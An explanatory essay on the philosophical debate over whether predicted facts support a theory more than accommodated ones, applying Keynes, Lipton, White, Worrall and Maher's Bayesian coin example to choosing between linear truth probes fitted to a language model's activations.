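# Prediction versus accommodation, and how to choose among truth probes in language models

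## Two ways to fit a fact, and what a truth probe is

Prediction versus accommodation is a dispute in the philosophy of science about how facts support theories. In the standard case, two scientists have theories that fit exactly the same facts. One developed her theory early and used it to predict some of the facts, which experiments later confirmed. The other waited until all the facts were known and built his theory to fit them. Many people feel at once that the facts support her theory more than his, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether they are right.

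The question also comes up with language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Researchers can fit simple classifiers, called truth probes, to the numbers a model computes internally to sort true statements from false ones. Several probes may do equally well on all the statements people already know to be true or false, but disagree about the rest. One natural way to choose among them is to wait and see which one correctly classifies the next statements whose truth people learn.

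Eric Barnes gives an everyday version of the two scientists in the opening chapter of *The Paradox of Predictivism*. An heir must choose between two financial advisers. Each can explain in detail why prices moved as they did over the past five years, but one gave his explanation before the five years began and the other gave hers afterwards. Most people would hire the one who spoke first. *State of the field*, by the philosophers Douglas and Magnus, describes a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then presents the evidence as a prediction. She has deceived people, but if prediction and accommodation support a theory equally, her lie has no bearing on whether her theory is true. That conclusion sounds wrong to most people, although some of their discomfort may come from disliking liars.

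In this debate, a theory *predicts* a fact when it gets the fact right although nobody built it to fit that fact. It *accommodates* a fact when it gets the fact right because its maker built it to. Barnes points out that this is a technical use of "predict". The predicted fact may be centuries old. *Predictivism* is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when it accommodated it.

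Much of the early argument was about which facts count as new. A fact is *temporally novel* for a theory if nobody knew it when the theory was built. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, two of the best-known twentieth-century defenders of prediction, had this kind of newness in mind. A fact is *use-novel* if it played no part in building the theory, whether or not anybody knew it.

Mercury's orbit illustrates how a fact can be use-novel without being temporally novel. The planet's perihelion, the point where it passes closest to the Sun, moves forward 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers knew about this excess well before November 1915, when Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravitation, accounts for all of it. So the fact was not temporally novel. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction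 versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts the philosopher Elie Zahar's 1973 argument that Einstein did not use Mercury's known behaviour to construct the theory. If Zahar is right, the fact was use-novel, and general relativity predicted it in the technical sense.

The "if" is needed. An editorial note on Einstein's calculations, *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript*, cites a letter of 1907 in which he already hoped that a new theory of gravitation would explain the anomaly. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso tried out a draft of the theory on Mercury and, as Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, report, it yielded only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. So Einstein knew the number, wanted it, and checked a draft against it. None of this shows that he adjusted his equations until 43 came out, which is what use-novelty would exclude. Still, if the shortfall of 1913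 helped to turn him against the draft, Mercury had some hand in the result, and it becomes hard to say whether he "used" it. (Scholars still divide over general relativity as a historical case.)

On the temporal reading, Mercury's support for general relativity would depend on whether astronomers happened to measure the orbit before or after 1915. Barnes calls it absurd that the force of evidence should depend on a date. Most philosophers agreed and moved to use-novelty, even though it is harder to apply. As Douglas and Magnus note, finding out what a theorist relied on is much harder than looking up a date. A theorist who knows a fact may even tailor the theory to it without noticing.

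Temporal novelty still has a smarole here, as evidence of use-novelty. Nobody can build a theory to fit a fact that nobody knows, so every temporally novel fact is also use-novel. The date is therefore evidence that the fact wasn't used to build the theory, and this is the evidence that the cheating scientist fakes.

In 1974 the philosopher Alan Musgrave proposed a third account, which counts a fact as novel for a theory if the best rival theory does not yield it. Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds qualify, since Newtonian mechanics does not straightforwardly yield them. Barnes sets this account aside because it makes predictivism trivial. A fact obviously supports a theory more when no competitor can explain it. That objection to Musgrave's definition seems right, but the trivial point is useful for probes.

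Predictivists also disagree about why prediction should matter. *Strong predictivism* holds that prediction in itself supports a theory more than accommodation does. *Weak predictivism* holds that prediction counts for more only because it is a sign of something else. It might indicate that the theorist has a reliable method, or that the theory is free of *overfitting*, which means fitting the accidents of the data so closely that accuracy on new data suffers. The philosopher David Harker, whom Douglas and Magnus discuss, considers prediction a fallible sign of explanatory power and thinks it is unnecessary when people can judge explanatory power directly.

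After completely inspecting a theory, its evidence and the theorist's method, a strong predictivist would still want to know which facts the theory was made to fit, but a weak predictivist would have no use for that information. Douglas and Magnus argue that working scientists never have such complete knowledge, so prediction remains a useful sign of a theory's merits in practice. They also suspect that it indicates different merits in different settings, and they would rather list those merits than reduce them to one.

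Neither kind of predictivist has to claim that prediction is always better than accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates *global* predictivism, which makes the claim for every case, from *local* predictivism, which makes it only for some. An example that Barnes borrows from the philosopher Deborah Mayo gives a good reason to prefer the local version. If someone averages the test scores of every student in a class, the resulting hypothesis about the class average fully accommodates the scores, yet the scores could hardly support it better.

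The dispute grew out of an older one about theories of unobservable things. In the eighteenth century David Hartley explained sleep, taste, memory and much else by vibrations in a subtle fluid in the nerves, and he offered the number of his explanations as evidence for the fluid. Critics replied that almost any theory can explain the known facts if its supporters may keep adjusting it. In the nineteenth century John Herschel and William Whewell proposed separating good hypotheses from those merely adjusted to fit known facts by asking whether they predicted anything new. Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that such successes serve "to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them any weight.

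Whewell made his best argument in the exchange that followed. Suppose someone copies out a long inscription whose last half-dozen letters are covered, and guesses the covered letters correctly. Whewell thought that person must have understood the inscription. Mill replied that the visible letters already provided nearly all the evidence, and that a reading that made sense of every one of them would probably fit the few remaining letters too, even if it was wrong. For example, somebody might have written the inscription to have two meanings. Barnes, following the historian Larry Laudan, says that neither Whewell nor Herschel ever explained why prediction should count for more. This is a little hard on Whewell, since his example at least starts to explain it by pointing out that guessing hidden letters takes more than copying visible ones, which a person can do without understanding them.

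### Activations, probes and truth directions

A language model takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. In a large model each list has thousands of entries. Suppose a researcher gives the model the sentence "Paris is in France" and copies the list for the last word from a layer in the middle of the stack. She now has the model's representation of the sentence at that layer, but no labels explaining what each number is for.

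A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that reads such a list and labels the statement true or false. A *linear* truth probe does this with a weighted sum. It has one weight for each activation. It multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

Here a₁ to a_d are the activations and w₁ to w_d are the weights. The probe labels the statement true if the score is above a fixed threshold and false otherwise. The probe does not change the model.

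The weights come from labelled statements. Researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activations. A fitting program starts with arbitrary weights, checks which statements fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and shifts the weights so that true statements score higher and false ones lower. It repeats the last two steps until the errors stop shrinking. A cruder method, which needs no repetition, subtracts the average activations over the false statements from the average over the true ones and uses the differences as weights.

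Geometry explains the word "direction". Each statement's list of d activations gives the coordinates of a point in a space with d dimensions. The weights describe an arrow in the same space, and the score measures how far along the arrow the statement's point lies. When the true statements lie further along than the false ones, the arrow is a *truth direction*.

A good fit shows only that the direction separates true from false among the labelled statements. Any other property that goes along with truth in that collection would separate them just as well, so a "truth probe" may be detecting that property instead.

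### Probe A and probe B

Suppose, then, that researchers have two truth probes for the same model. Probe A follows what the model's own information supports, meaning what a careful reasoner would conclude from everything that the training text put into the model. Probe B follows what most people would say. The researchers do not know this about their probes. They see two lists of several thousand weights. (One plan for finding a truth direction would narrow a model's many features to a few candidates, and would leave them facing just this sort of choice.)

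A toy model with only two activations illustrates the problem. The first activation is high when the model's information supports a statement, and the second is high when most people would agree with it. Probe A has weights (1, 0), probe B has weights (0, 1), and both have a threshold of zero. The towns in the last row are invented.

| Statement | Activations | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
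| Paris is in France | (2, 3) | 2: true | 3: true |
| Oxygen is a metal | (−3, −1) | −3: false | −1: false |
| Next year's census will count more people in Halmouth than in Dunwell | (−1, 2) | −1: false | 2: true |

Most people would say Halmouth, because it is famous and used to be much larger. But the model's training text included records of births and new housing that favour Dunwell. The two truth directions are at right angles to each other, yet the probes agree on both known facts. In a real model, the relevant information is usually spread over many activations, so the researchers cannot settle the matter by looking at the weights.

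They test both probes on more known facts, using a set of labelled statements that the fitting program never touched, and both probes classify every statement correctly. These facts are use-novel for both probes, so each has already made some successful predictions. But none of the facts is temporally novel, and none distinguishes one probe from the other. Popular errors, such as the belief that humans use only a tenth of their brains, would quickly distinguish them, and a sensible researcher would look for some. Suppose that this test set contains none.

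The remaining statements are the *disputed statements*, to which the two probes give opposite labels. In this example they concern facts that nobody knows yet. The probes are like Mill's two readings of one inscription, except that they differ on some of the covered letters. When the census appears and Dunwell proves larger, probe A is right about a fact that probe B got wrong. Everybody in the old debate could agree that this favours probe A. It is Musgrave's kind of novelty, the trivial kind, where one candidate yields the fact and its rival does not.

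The choice is harder if someone refits probe B after adding the census result, and every other disputed statement settled since, to the labelled statements. The refitted probe gets them all right, so the two probes again fit the same facts. But they differ as the two scientists did, because probe A predicted the later facts and the refitted probe accommodated them. The researchers must decide which probe to trust on the next statement that nobody can check.

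Does success on later facts deserve more weight than fit to earlier ones, and why? The reason matters as much as the answer, because it determines how far any advantage of prediction carries over to probes. If strong predictivism is true, the advantage should carry over without further argument. If only weak predictivism is true, it carries over only to the extent that probes share whatever prediction is a sign of in science. Some candidates, such as a theorist's insight or wish to be right, have no obvious counterpart in a program that adjusts weights.

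## Arguments from how a theory was built

The most extreme predictivist position is the *null support thesis*, which holds that a fact gives a theory no support if the theorist used it to build the theory. On this view, the census result would support probe A but not the refitted probe B. The labelled statements would support neither probe, because the fitting program used them to set the weights.

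According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thesis goes back to Bacon and Descartes, and Popper and Lakatos also accepted it, although they thought that no evidence confirms a theory. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued for it in 1984. He wrote that if a theorist builds the known facts into a hypothesis, "these facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their agreement with it is no evidence that it is true.

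Colin Howson, another philosopher, replied that a hypothesis has a fixed content once somebody has stated it. A given fact either contradicts that content or doesn't, and chance has nothing to do with it. What could have turned out differently was the experiment, and Howson accused Giere of confusing the experiment with its result. This seems a little quick. Giere could restate his point as one about the theorist, who would have produced a fitting hypothesis whatever the experiment had shown. (Mayo's reply deals with that version by asking whether the hypothesis would still have fitted if it were false.)

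Howson's counterexample is harder to answer. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, 1,000 times. She gets 300 black tickets and proposes that 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black, give or take three percentage points. She built this hypothesis entirely from the draws. If she had drawn 600 black tickets, she would have proposed 60 per cent instead, so in Giere's sense the draws had no chance of refuting her. Yet by ordinary statistical standards they are very good evidence for her hypothesis, and she has no other evidence. The null support thesis is therefore false as a general claim. According to Douglas and Magnus, predictivists now largely agree that accommodated facts give some support, and argue only that predicted facts give more.

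### Keynes and the theorist's reasons

If accommodated facts can support a theory, perhaps they support it just as well as predicted ones. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought so. In 1921 he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why it nevertheless looks real. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the facts usually have some reason for proposing it. People who build a hypothesis to fit the facts may have no reason except the fit. When the facts are in, the early hypothesis has two things in its favour and the late one has only one, but the order of events contributes nothing. If the early hypothesis was a mere guess, Keynes added, its luck in coming first does not make it any better. (Howson agreed, and later put the point as a comparison of prior probabilities.)

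In the earlier example of the two financial advisers, the one who explained the price changes beforehand presumably knew something relevant, perhaps about shipping costs. On Keynes's view, an heir who heard and understood both advisers' reasons should compare those reasons and ignore when the advisers gave them.

Most heirs want an adviser because they couldn't do that themselves. But even an heir who can't follow talk of shipping costs can work out that someone who committed herself in advance probably had a reason. So although Keynes meant his explanation to debunk predictivism, it gives people who don't know the theorist's reasons good grounds for preferring predictions, which is weak predictivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Keynes and Howson wrote before anyone had distinguished weak predictivism from strong, and that it is unclear what they would have thought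 of it.

Barnes argues that when a credible scientist endorses a theory without relying on a certain fact, her endorsement suggests that she has background beliefs that favour the theory. If the fact then turns out as the theory requires, the success also confirms those beliefs, which in turn support the theory. Endorsing a theory because it fits the fact does not test the scientist's background beliefs in this way. A theorist's reasons can be mistaken, and a successful prediction is some evidence that they are not, whereas Keynes wrote as if the reasons could simply be added to the facts. Repeated successes also make it difficult to dismiss a theorist as a guesser, as with the person in Patrick Maher's thought experiment who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses.

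### Why should anyone care what the theorist intended?

Keynes thought the support came from the theorist's reasons, but asking whether she built her theory to fit a fact also brings in her aims. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" seem to have no important bearing on how credible the theory is. Barnes calls the opposing view, that facts about scientists' lives count in judging their theories, "biographicalism", and he says many philosophers reject predictivism because it implies this view.

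Michael Gardner raised the practical objection that scientists have to choose between rival theories now, while historians may not get to the unpublished papers that show how the theories were built until the rivalry is over. Alan Musgrave objected that two scientists can reach the same theory by different routes. If only one of them used a certain fact to build it, that fact would have to support the theory less when that scientist proposes it than when the other does, which sounds absurd.

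However, an example that Barnes takes from Howson supports the opposite conclusion. In one version, somebody plots a set of measurements and draws the smoothest curve that passes through all of them, which is bizarrely irregular. In a second version, somebody draws that same curve first, and the measurements then fall on it. Although the curve and the points are the same in both versions, anyone watching the second would want to know how the person did it, and would probably trust the curve to predict where the next point will fall.

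Leplin seems right that the theorist's intentions don't change how the curve relates to the points, but it doesn't follow that an onlooker should ignore them. A car dealer's nervousness doesn't harm the engine, but a buyer who can't open the bonnet would be wise to notice it. Weak predictivists generally reply in this way, and they then have to say what hidden feature of the theory the intentions are evidence of.

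Gardner's worry mostly doesn't apply to truth probes, because researchers can keep a list of the labelled statements they gave the fitting program and don't have to rely on anyone's diaries. Leplin's complaint still applies, because someone could ask why that list should matter once the probe's finished weights are available.

### Fudging

Peter Lipton answers that a theory built to fit a fact may have a flaw that is hard to see. The standard example comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. Many chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but some substances turned out to gain weight when they burn. Some defenders of the theory, including the chemist Gren, proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, so that losing it makes a thing heavier. This fits the measurements, but chemists had good reason to think that substances do not have negative weight, and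 they knew that many things become lighter when burned. According to Barnes, even some supporters of phlogiston found the proposal unconvincing.

A theorist who has to arrive at a known result may bend the theory to get there, perhaps without noticing. Lipton called this *fudging*. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, explains that in Lipton's account, bending the theory itself makes it less simple, while bending the auxiliary assumptions, which connect the theory with observations, makes the evidence less relevant to it. A theorist who doesn't know a fact has no motive to fudge her theory to fit it, so if the theory gets the fact right, she didn't fudge it to fit that fact. She may still have fudged the theory to fit other facts that she did know.

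An obvious objection is that people could look for the fudge itself instead of asking about the theorist. Scerri and Worrall (2001) raise it in a footnote to *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, their study of Mendeleev. They say that suspicions have no place in an objective account of evidence, and that experts would settle any suspicion by checking whether the theorist had fudged. The phlogiston case supports them. Chemists could see what was wrong with negative weight by comparing it with what they knew about other substances, without having to ask about Gren's motives.

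Lipton replies that the support a theory gets from evidence is "translucent, not transparent". Scientists can misjudge how well the evidence supports a theory, and a scientist who has just adjusted his own theory may sincerely find the adjustment natural.

Suppose a reader of scientific papers knows that one in five accommodating theories contains a fudge, and that she notices half of these fudges. Out of 100 such theories, 20 contain a fudge and she catches 10. Of the 90 she passes, 10, or one in nine, still contain a fudge, and she can't tell which. So when a theory passes her inspection, it is reasonable for her to trust it a little less if she learns that its author built it to fit the result. If she noticed every fudge, learning this would make no difference.

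So Lipton's disagreement with Scerri and Worrall is largely about how many fudges experts miss, which nobody seems to have counted. Syrjänen notes that Lipton gives no evidence that fudging misleads scientists in practice, and no way of measuring how badly someone has fudged a theory. Lipton did expect the danger to be greatest for complex theories such as general relativity, which have many places to hide a fudge. A simple generalisation, such as that all sparrows use a particular courtship song, has hardly any, so it makes little difference whether someone proposes it before or after watching the sparrows.

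Truth probes are very different from the sparrow example. When the census shows that Dunwell is larger than Halmouth, the fitting program has to change probe B's weights so that the statement that Halmouth is larger comes out false. In the toy model with two activations, it can do that only by giving more relative weight to the activation that tracks the model's information. Weights of (3, 1), for instance, get all three statements right. This change improves probe B and brings it closer to probe A. But a real model has thousands of other activations, and the program may well get the right answer by using one that has nothing to do with truth and happens to be low for this statement. Researchers would have great difficulty telling the improvement from the fudge by looking at the new weights. Knowing that the program had the census result is then a useful warning, even though the program has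 no motive to fudge.

Theorists can also have a motive to manipulate data. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result and then measures it herself would like the result to match her prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Finnur Dellsén, who argues that accommodated data are therefore *less* likely to be manipulated or fabricated, which is an advantage of accommodation. His point is weaker when someone else does the measuring, as in Halmouth, where the office that counts the population has no stake in either probe.

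### White's archer

Syrjänen reports that hardly anyone in this debate still accepts an older argument, which did not depend on hidden flaws. According to that argument, if a theorist built her theory to fit a fact, that explains why it fits, but if she didn't, only the truth of the theory could explain the fit. Therefore only predicted facts are evidence that the theory is true. But whether a theory entails a fact is a matter of logic, and no cause could explain it, any more than a cause could explain why seven is a prime number. The theorist's purpose and the theory's truth are also facts about different things, so it's unclear why one explanation should exclude the other.

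In 2003 Roger White rebuilt the argument by changing what needs explaining. A theory's entailing a fact has no cause, but a theorist's choice of a theory does. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The theorist selected a theory that entails the datum (the fact in question).
2. One possible explanation is that she designed the theory to entail it.
3. Another is that her selection was reliably aimed at the truth, meaning that whatever led her to this theory gave her a good chance of arriving at a true one.
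4. If she designed the theory to entail the datum, then her having selected such a theory is no evidence that her aim is reliable.
5. If she did not, it is evidence that her aim is reliable.
6. A theory is more likely to be true if the theorist's aim is reliable, so the datum supports the theory more when she did not design the theory to fit it.

White compares the theorist to an archer. The bull's-eye stands for the true theory, and the ring around it for all the theories that entail the datum. Skilled archers who aim at the bull's-eye land within the ring nine times in ten, and unskilled archers do so one time in ten. Suppose an onlooker thinks an archer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. After seeing her arrow land within the ring, the onlooker should become 90 per cent confident that she is skilled. But if she was allowed to walk up to the target and push the arrow in anywhere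 within the ring, its position is no evidence of skill, because anyone can do that. The onlooker should then stay at 50 per cent.

Step 4 is too strong. It assumes that anyone who wants a theory that entails the datum can find one, which is sometimes false. Einstein wanted his 1913 draft theory to account for Mercury's orbit, but it fell well short. When a fit is that hard to achieve, achieving it shows some ability even if the theorist was aiming for it, so accommodation would still be evidence of reliability, though weaker. The step is closer to the truth for truth probes, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can usually accommodate a few more statements.

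White calls his view *strong* predictivism, which is surprising, since it treats prediction as a sign of reliable aim. He does so because the advantage of prediction would not entirely disappear even for an observer who had all the evidence and background knowledge available to scientists at the time. How reliably a theorist aims depends on the accuracy of her instruments, how far people can trust their senses, and whether scientists have sound principles for weighing evidence. Nobody can directly observe how reliable all of that is, so even this observer would learn something from a successful prediction.

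White's observation seems correct, but it does not make the view a strong form of predictivism in the usual sense, which holds that prediction would matter even to someone who knew exactly how reliable the method was. His observer has all the evidence but doesn't know how reliable the method is. If she knew exactly, she would no longer need to know that the theorist had not designed the theory to fit the datum.

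White's argument is also awkward to apply to two probes. The closest counterpart to the archer is the procedure that produced them, including the fitting program and the labelled statements. If one procedure produced both probes, then probe A's success with the census and probe B's failure both bear on the reliability of that procedure. The census result would be evidence about the two probes, but it would hardly show that probe A came from a more reliable source.

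### Free parameters and conditional support

John Worrall's account is about the theory and has little to do with the theorist. Many theories consist of a core claim and some quantities that the core claim leaves open, which he calls *free parameters*. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, describes a nineteenth-century physicist who already accepts that light consists of waves. This core claim does not tell her the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. To find out, she shines the light through two narrow slits onto a screen, where it makes a pattern of bright and dark fringes. With a couple of simplifications, the wave theory implies that

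λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the slits, D is the distance from the slits to the screen, and X is the distance from the central fringe to the next one. She can measure everything on the right-hand side. If the slits are half a millimetre apart, the screen is one metre away and the next fringe is 1.18 millimetres from the centre, the wavelength is about 590 billionths of a metre.

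A physicist can use the wave theory of light to calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the spacing of interference fringes. She then has a more specific theory, that light consists of waves and that sodium light has this wavelength. For someone who already accepts the wave theory, the measurement is practically conclusive evidence for the specific version. It gives someone who doubts that light is a wave no reason to accept the theory, because a slightly wider spacing would only have led her to calculate a different wavelength. Worrall therefore says that a fact used to fix a free parameter gives only *conditional* support. It supports the specific theory if there is independent reason to accept the core claim, but it does not support the core claim itself.

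He compares this with a trick used by some creationists, who hold that God created the universe in 4004 BC, more or less as it is now. When geologists find fossils, these creationists add that God put patterns in the rocks that look like the remains of extinct animals. Anyone who already accepts their core claim has excellent reason to accept the addition, but the fossils give nobody a reason to become a creationist. Logically, the physicist did the same thing with her fringes, but other evidence already favoured the wave theory.

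A fact can support the core claim itself in two ways. In one, the scientist uses one fact to fix the parameter, and the resulting theory then gets another fact right. For example, the wave theory also implies a formula for light passing through a single slit, with the same wavelength in it. Since the two-slit experiment has already fixed the wavelength, the physicist can calculate where the single-slit fringes should fall. If they fall there, the success supports the wave theory in general.

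In the other case, the fact follows from the core claim with hardly any added assumptions. From time to time Mars appears to stop and move backwards against the stars. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a smaller circle to the planet's path to reproduce this. If the planets go round the Sun, as Copernicus held, Mars appears to move backwards whenever the faster Earth overtakes it. Astronomers had known about the backward motion for centuries, but Worrall holds that it still supports Copernicus's core claim. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he rejects the idea that the order in which theory and evidence appeared can matter in itself.

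This is also his answer to the urn. The draws support the hypothesis that 30 per cent of the tickets are black only if the proportion stays the same and every ticket has an equal chance of being drawn. If someone were secretly swapping the tickets, the estimate could be badly wrong, and the 300 black tickets don't rule that out. His answer is less convincing for Mayo's class average, which follows from the test scores by arithmetic. Syrjänen agrees with several critics that it is odd to treat the rules of arithmetic as a core theory that still needs independent support. Worrall could perhaps accept this without giving up much of his view, since conditional support is as good as any other kind when nobody doubts the condition.

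His account handles the complaint about biography better. The test is whether the wave theory gave anyone a way to work out the wavelength without the fringes, which it did not. Whether a particular physicist happened to use them makes no difference. Musgrave's two scientists are not a problem for the account either. One might use two slits to fix the wavelength and then predict the single-slit pattern, while the other does the reverse. They would disagree about which fact was predicted, but either way the theory needed one fact to fix the wavelength and then predicted the other. A theory that needed neither fact would get credit for both, and one that had to be adjusted to fit both would get credit for neither.

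The weakest part of Worrall's account is his justification for why a fact that nobody needed for fixing parameters should support the core claim. He appeals to the feeling that it would be a miracle if a theory had such successes and were completely on the wrong track. He admits that this isn't much of a justification and says he knows of no better one. He also gives no precise test for when a fact follows "naturally" from a core claim.

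A truth probe's weights are free parameters fitted to labelled statements, as the wavelength was fitted to the fringes. If some direction in the model follows the model's information, the labelled statements are evidence that probe A has found it. They are equally good evidence that probe B has found the direction that follows popular opinion, if there is one. Both claims can be true, so the known facts could not settle which probe to choose. The census result can support a claim about what probe A follows because it wasn't used to fit probe A's weights. It was used to refit probe B, so it gives probe B only the same conditional support as the labelled statements. However, the wave theory already had a core claim, whereas a probe is just a list of weights, so researchers have to supply the claim by proposing what the probe follows.

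### What each argument takes prediction to be a sign of

Giere thought that a fact used to build a theory can't be evidence for it, so he didn't need to treat prediction as a sign of something else. The other accounts do treat it that way, and each implies that a sufficiently well-informed person could ignore whether a fact was predicted.

| Account | What prediction is a sign of | Who can do without the sign |
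|---|---|---|
| Keynes | The theorist had other grounds for the theory | Someone who can weigh those grounds |
| Barnes | The theorist's background beliefs are true | Someone who already knows whether they are |
| Lipton | Nobody bent the theory to reach this fact | Someone who notices every fudge |
| White | The theorist's selection was reliably aimed at the truth | Someone who knows how reliable it was |
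| Worrall | The theory did not need this fact to fix a parameter | Someone who can trace what the theory needed |

Syrjänen groups accounts of prediction's advantage over accommodation by the source of that advantage. Lipton's account is about the dangers of accommodation, White's and Barnes's are about the theorist, and Worrall's is about the logical relation between theory and fact.

These differences can lead to different verdicts. Worrall considers a scientist who blindly guesses the wavelength of sodium light and, by luck, hits the value that the fringes later give. On his account, the fringes still don't support the wave theory, because the theory gave her no reason to choose that number. Keynes would agree that her luck adds no support. Lipton could say that she didn't fudge her theory to fit the fringes. On White's account, an onlooker who didn't know that she had guessed should become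 more confident in her method, then give up that added confidence on learning that she had. The researchers are in this onlooker's position with probe A, because they have seen it get the census right but don't know whether that was luck.

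## What probability theory says about the order of theory and evidence

*Bayes' rule*, a formula for revising a probability based on evidence, is the usual tool for judging how likely it is that a success was luck. Bayesians are philosophers and statisticians who treat confidence in a theory as a probability and use this formula to revise it.

A formula might seem a good way to end the argument over prediction, but it hasn't ended it. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, quote a count that Stephen Brush made in 1994. He found philosophers defending all four possible positions: that Bayesian analysis is right because it favours prediction, right because it doesn't, wrong because it does, and wrong because it doesn't. Much of this disagreement turns out to be about what to put into the formula, which is

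P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the upright bar means "given". P(H) is the *prior probability*, which is how probable H was before the evidence came in. P(H | E) is how probable it is afterwards. For comparing two hypotheses it is easier to use odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

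Mortera and Thompson give the example of a screening test for a disease that 1 per cent of people have. The test is positive for 99 per cent of people with the disease and 5 per cent of people without it. Before the test, the odds that a given person has the disease are 1 to 99. A positive result is 19.8 times as probable if the person has the disease as if they don't, so the odds become 19.8 to 99, or 1 to 5, which is a probability of about 17 per cent.

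Now suppose she also has a rash that is three times as common among people with the disease. That raises the odds to 3 to 5. A doctor who notices the rash first will go from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, and the test will then take him to 3 to 5 as well. A doctor who has both facts in front of him for a week before he thinks of the disease will also get 3 to 5. (This assumes that the rash affects the chance of a positive test only by way of the disease. Without that assumption the sums are longer, but the order still makes no difference.)

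If the hypotheses are fixed and the evidence is fully stated, the order in which they came does not affect how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, accepts this but argues that prediction can still have special value, because whether anybody predicted a result is also a fact and may belong to the evidence. Learning that a scientist's theory fits the results is different evidence from learning that it fits and that she stated it before she saw them.

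The extra clause can change the likelihood ratio only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. This requires a connection between how she arrived at her theory and whether it is true.

### Maher's coin caller

Maher connects the order of theory and evidence to the reliability of the method behind the predictions. In his thought experiment, 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin give results that look random. One person, the reciter, watches the tosses, reads back the results, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person, the caller, predicted all 100 tosses before the first one. She got the first 99 right, and she also predicted heads for the hundredth. When Maher asked people how probable heads was on the hundredth toss, they said about one half in the reciter's case and nearly one in the caller's.

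Both people assert the same hypothesis H, which is the list of 99 results plus heads at the end. Both have the same results E in their favour. Let M_H mean that the person's method, whatever it is, produced H, and let O mean that the person had been given the results before producing it. Maher's inequality is then

P(H | M_H, E, not O) > P(H | M_H, E, O)

In words, H is more probable if the person didn't have the results when she produced it than if she did.

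He proves it for the simple case in which a method is either perfect or no better than guessing. The proof has two steps. First, correct calls make it more probable that the caller's method is perfect, because a perfect method always gives correct calls and guessing rarely gives a long run of them. Reciting known results correctly does not have this effect. Second, if R means that the method is perfect and δ is the probability that a mere guess about the next toss will be right, then

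P(next call is right) = P(R) + δ × (1 − P(R))

where P(R) is the probability of a perfect method once the calls are in. Anything that raises P(R) therefore raises the probability that the next call is right, as long as δ is below 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher later showed that the result also holds when methods can have any degree of reliability. Colin Howson and Allan Franklin found a shorter derivation for the coin, which Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, sets out again.

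Suppose, for example, that an onlooker thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the caller has a perfect method, and she then calls ten coin tosses correctly. A perfect method would guarantee this result, while guessing would produce it with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The odds that she has a perfect method therefore rise from 1:999 to 1,024:999, a probability of about 0.51. Her next call is certain to be right if her method is perfect and has a 0.5 chance of being right if she is guessing, so the probability that it is right is 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.49, or about 0.75.

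| Correct calls so far | Probability that her method is perfect | Probability that her next call is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.506 | 0.753 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

The reciter stays in the top row no matter how many results he repeats. Anyone can repeat ten tosses he has just seen, whether or not he has a method for predicting them, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

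This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which implies that the order in which the onlooker learns of the calls and the results makes no difference. If he sees the ten tosses first and later opens a sealed envelope containing the calls she wrote down the day before the tosses, he should still end up at 0.51. It matters only whether the results could have influenced the calls.

Maher notes that his inequality can fail. It fails if the onlooker is already certain that the method is perfect or that it is guesswork, since no run of calls can change his mind. It can also fail if the decision to show someone the earlier results is itself a clue to the next one. For example, the experimenter might toss the coin 100 times beforehand, then bring in a reciter if the hundredth toss was heads and a caller if it was tails. Anyone who knew this would trust a reciter who predicted heads for that toss, but not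 a caller who did. Maher thinks such arrangements are rare in science, which seems right.

Hudson (2006), in *Howson on Novel Prediction*, concludes that prediction has an advantage when the onlooker initially doubts that the caller knows anything, and loses it when he is already sure that she does. But the advantage is large only when the onlooker has doubts that the number of successes could overcome. If he starts by giving her a one in a million chance of knowing anything, ten correct calls raise that to only about one in a thousand, and her next call is still practically an even bet. If he starts at 0.99, the reciter's next call already has a 0.995 chance of being right, so the caller can hardly do better.

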